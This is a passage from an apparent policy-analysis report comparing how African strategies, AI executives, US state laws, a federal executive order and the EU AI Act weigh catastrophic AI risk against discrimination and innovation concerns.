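The company results are less useful for this comparison because the researchers left out the plans in which companies explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They studied only the policies that tell customers what they may not do with a model. Companies discuss biological and cyber risks most directly in the omitted plans, so the results make catastrophic risk look less important to companies than it was. The omission does not affect the finding that none of the companies' policies covered AI that undermines workers'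 rights or makes jobs worse, which Biden's order warned against.

### African national strategies

American documents dominate most of these collections. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) instead read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and public statements, for *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*. They rated every strategy "High" for its emphasis on development, but their ratings for safety varied much more.

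| Safety rating | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

"Safety" in these ratings includes much of the rights-and-fairness framing. Iluobe and Selvan count algorithmic bias, surveillance and disinformation as near-term safety problems, and they found that governments wrote overwhelmingly about such problems. Kenya's strategy, for example, deals with lost jobs and the power of technology platforms. Governments paid little attention to longer-term dangers, such as a few companies or states gaining too much power or advanced systems acting against human interests.

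The African texts strike a similar balance to the Paris and New Delhi declarations, except that they mention algorithmic bias. Kenya and Nigeria had signed the Seoul ministers' statement on severe risks, yet Iluobe and Selvan found no sustained discussion of such risks in the African texts. Signing a summit text therefore does not reliably predict what a government writes in its own policy.

The ratings rest on the two researchers' own judgment and do not always match the accompanying discussion. Ethiopia's strategy, for instance, is rated fairly high on safety, but the discussion places the country among those focused on adoption. Because the study covers only one point in time, its uniformly high ratings for development show that African governments care a great deal about growth, but not that growth displaced other priorities.

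### Two studies of how advocates talk about AI

Two discourse studies from 2025 describe innovation as competing with the other framings, but neither analyzes government texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose three manifestos to represent distinct positions, and that choice largely determines how divided the camps appear. They also call the result a snapshot, so it is not evidence that one camp gained influence over time.

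*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, by Héctor Pérez-Urbina, examines change over time in 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. Pérez-Urbina coded sentences as expressing or challenging an excessive faith in technology, then compared the totals for each text. He found that the executives' views became more polarized and, on the whole, more enthusiastic after the launch of ChatGPT. He also found that they often acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the answer.

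This is reasonable evidence about people who lobby governments, but executives are likely to sound more enthusiastic about a new product when their companies are selling it. Their texts cannot establish his broader claim that governments turned from safety to innovation.

Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments had presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force that required political leadership. Some of the innovation framing therefore predates ChatGPT and the first of the summits, which makes it less likely that one framing simply displaced another.

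### State laws on catastrophic risk and discrimination

Binding laws are a better test of priorities than speeches, because legislators have to decide who must comply and what happens to those who don't. In the United States, the main binding AI laws have come from the states. California and New York have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, while Colorado passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination and then replaced it.

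| Law | Main concern | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Algorithmic discrimination | Take reasonable care to prevent it; assess impacts every year; run a risk management program | Replaced before it took effect |
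| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about people | Disclose the use of AI; keep records | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |

The catastrophic-risk laws apply to very few companies. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state had opened registration by November 2026. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

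Colorado's 2024 law reached much further, covering both the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and the organizations that use them for important decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. In August 2025 he called a special session over the law's costs to businesses and to state and local governments. Legislators could not agree on amendments and only postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) explains. State representative Brianna Titone argued that consumers wanted the law, Government Technology reported.

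Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and the original law never took effect (Braidwood, 2026, *Colorado's AI Act was repealed and replaced by SB 26-189*). Legislators acted after critics said the old duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. They removed the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Companies still have to tell people about AI used in important decisions. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, though in many cases a company first gets 60 days to fix the problem.

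Discrimination is still illegal. Under the new law, courts can hold developers and users of AI liable for unlawful discrimination according to each one's share of the fault, but Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* points out that the claim must rest on existing statutes such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act. Someone refused a job can therefore still sue, but companies no longer have a duty to look for discrimination beforehand.

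The state laws fit the double-loss hypothesis better than the shift hypothesis. In both areas, legislators found it much easier to make companies publish information than to make them prevent harm. Catastrophic-risk laws in California and New York survived and Colorado's fairness law did not, as the shift hypothesis predicts, but the Californian and New York laws are mostly about disclosure, and so is Colorado's replacement. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter catastrophic-risk bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down.

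The number of companies affected also matters. A few wealthy developers can afford to write safety frameworks, and several already did so voluntarily. Colorado's duties would have applied to banks, employers, hospitals and public bodies, all of which could complain to their legislators. Colorado does not represent every state, however. Illinois, for example, amended its Human Rights Act through House Bill 3773 to cover employment discrimination by AI, effective January 2026.

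### The federal order on state AI laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at replacing a patchwork of state AI rules with a light national framework. Earlier that year, the White House had proposed in its AI Action Plan to restrict federal funding to some states because of their AI policies. In the December order, Trump singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently.

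Trump did not name California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed that September, or argue that catastrophic risk was exaggerated. But his order could still affect laws like SB 53. Trump told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that make models change truthful answers and any that unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information. Colorado's law was the obvious target of the provision on truthful answers, and the disclosure provision could cover a law requiring published safety frameworks.

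Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. He told them to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and state governments' own use of AI. He did not name discrimination or catastrophic risk among these exceptions. The White House had published a national policy framework by April 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

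The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's original AI act, objecting to its language on algorithmic discrimination, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. The department's lawyers argued that a duty to reduce "unintentional bias" may conflict with the Constitution, according to Securiti's *Global AI Regulations Roundup* (2026). Trump had made a similar argument against disparate impact in Executive Order 14281.

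Federal pressure may have helped to end the Colorado law, but it was not the original cause. Polis had doubts when he signed the law, six months before Trump won the election, and legislators postponed it four months before the December order. The order is better evidence of the administration's views. Trump objected to what fairness rules require, whereas laws on catastrophic risk were threatened mainly because they are state laws that burden AI companies.

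### The European Union's timetable

The EU put both framings into one law, the AI Act of 2024, but the rules for each took effect on different dates. Some rights protections came first, in February 2025, when bans took effect on several practices, including social scoring and, with some exceptions, software that infers people's emotions at work or school.

Duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the code of practice that developers can use to show compliance concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to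 start on 2 August 2026.

Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and access to public benefits, were also due to take effect in August 2026. The Blueprint focused most on these settings. The duties include checking data for bias and having people oversee the system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Under the version being negotiated the following spring, most of these uses would have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028. AgentScout's *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026) reports that talks between the European Parliament and member states failed on 28 April 2026, and it still described them as stalled on 8 May.

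Under the original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models already came a year before those for high-risk uses. The proposed delay would widen the gap to 28 months. Colorado's legislators modeled their 2024 law partly on the AI Act. These are the two best-known laws requiring organizations to check AI for discrimination, and both faced pressure for delay before their main duties began.

The European delay had a practical reason as well as a political one. Companies were supposed to use detailed technical standards to show that high-risk systems complied, but the bodies writing those standards were late. Developers of general-purpose models already had the code of practice. Writing one code for a small group of similar companies is simpler than writing standards for every employer, bank and public agency that might use AI, so the timetable probably reflects the difficulty of the two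 tasks as much as which harm European governments took more seriously.
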